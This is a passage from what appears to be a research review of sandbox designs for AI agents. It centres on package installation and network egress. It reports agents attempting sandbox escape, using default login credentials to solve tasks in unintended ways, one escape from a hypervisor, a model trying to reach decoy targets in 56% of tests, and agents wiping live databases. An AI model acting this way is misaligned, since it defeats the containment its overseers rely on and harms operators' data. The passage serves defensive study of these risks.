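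For package installation, Keirstead and Podala Narasimha agree that the sandbox should start with no live route to outside packages and that any exception should need a decision made outside the sandbox. OpenAI moved its platform in the same direction when it removed Artifactory.

### Evidence against current models

No test described above compares these designs when an agent has full control of a package service. The evidence for each part is indirect and varies widely in quality.

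The best real example is still the connection that OpenAI's outbound controls blocked on July 9. It supports keeping network rules out of the workload's reach, but it was only one attempt. OpenAI's rebuilt package server withstood three attempts on July 6 and failed two days later, so a short period without an escape is weak evidence that a design holds.

Marchand and colleagues did not test whether models could escape the hypervisor. However, models found four unintended ways to succeed while the researchers were developing the tasks. Two of these used default login credentials on the surrounding virtual machine, and the researchers then removed those credentials. Even a strong barrier offers little protection if its password is known. The escape described by Trail of Bits shows that at least one agent could defeat a hypervisor outright.

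There is less evidence for the newer architectures. Abdollahi and colleagues' evaluation measured Airlock's speed, and Podala Narasimha reports no measured rates of successful attack. OpenAI says it attacked its own research environment to test it, but its August documents give no attack success rates for the redesign.

OpenAI tested whether its models try to attack by placing decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and switching off the production safeguards. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This suggests that Astra would be less likely than Sol to attack any of these designs. It does not show how well the designs would hold against a model that tried, or against malicious code in a package.

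In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for removing access that an agent does not need. They rebuilt reported agent incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. In one, a program's tests used the same database as the live website. Agents wiped the live data in about half of the runs, but never in 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% once the suspected cause was removed. Most of the incidents were accidents during ordinary work, so the figures don't measure resistance to a determined intruder.

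The main argument for a mirror without an onward route, or for packages loaded in advance, is therefore that a model that compromises the service, however capable, can't use a connection the service doesn't have. A test would still be worthwhile, because operators make mistakes about which connections exist. They could give an agent administrator control of the package server, place a harmless marked machine outside the boundary, and see whether the agent reaches it.
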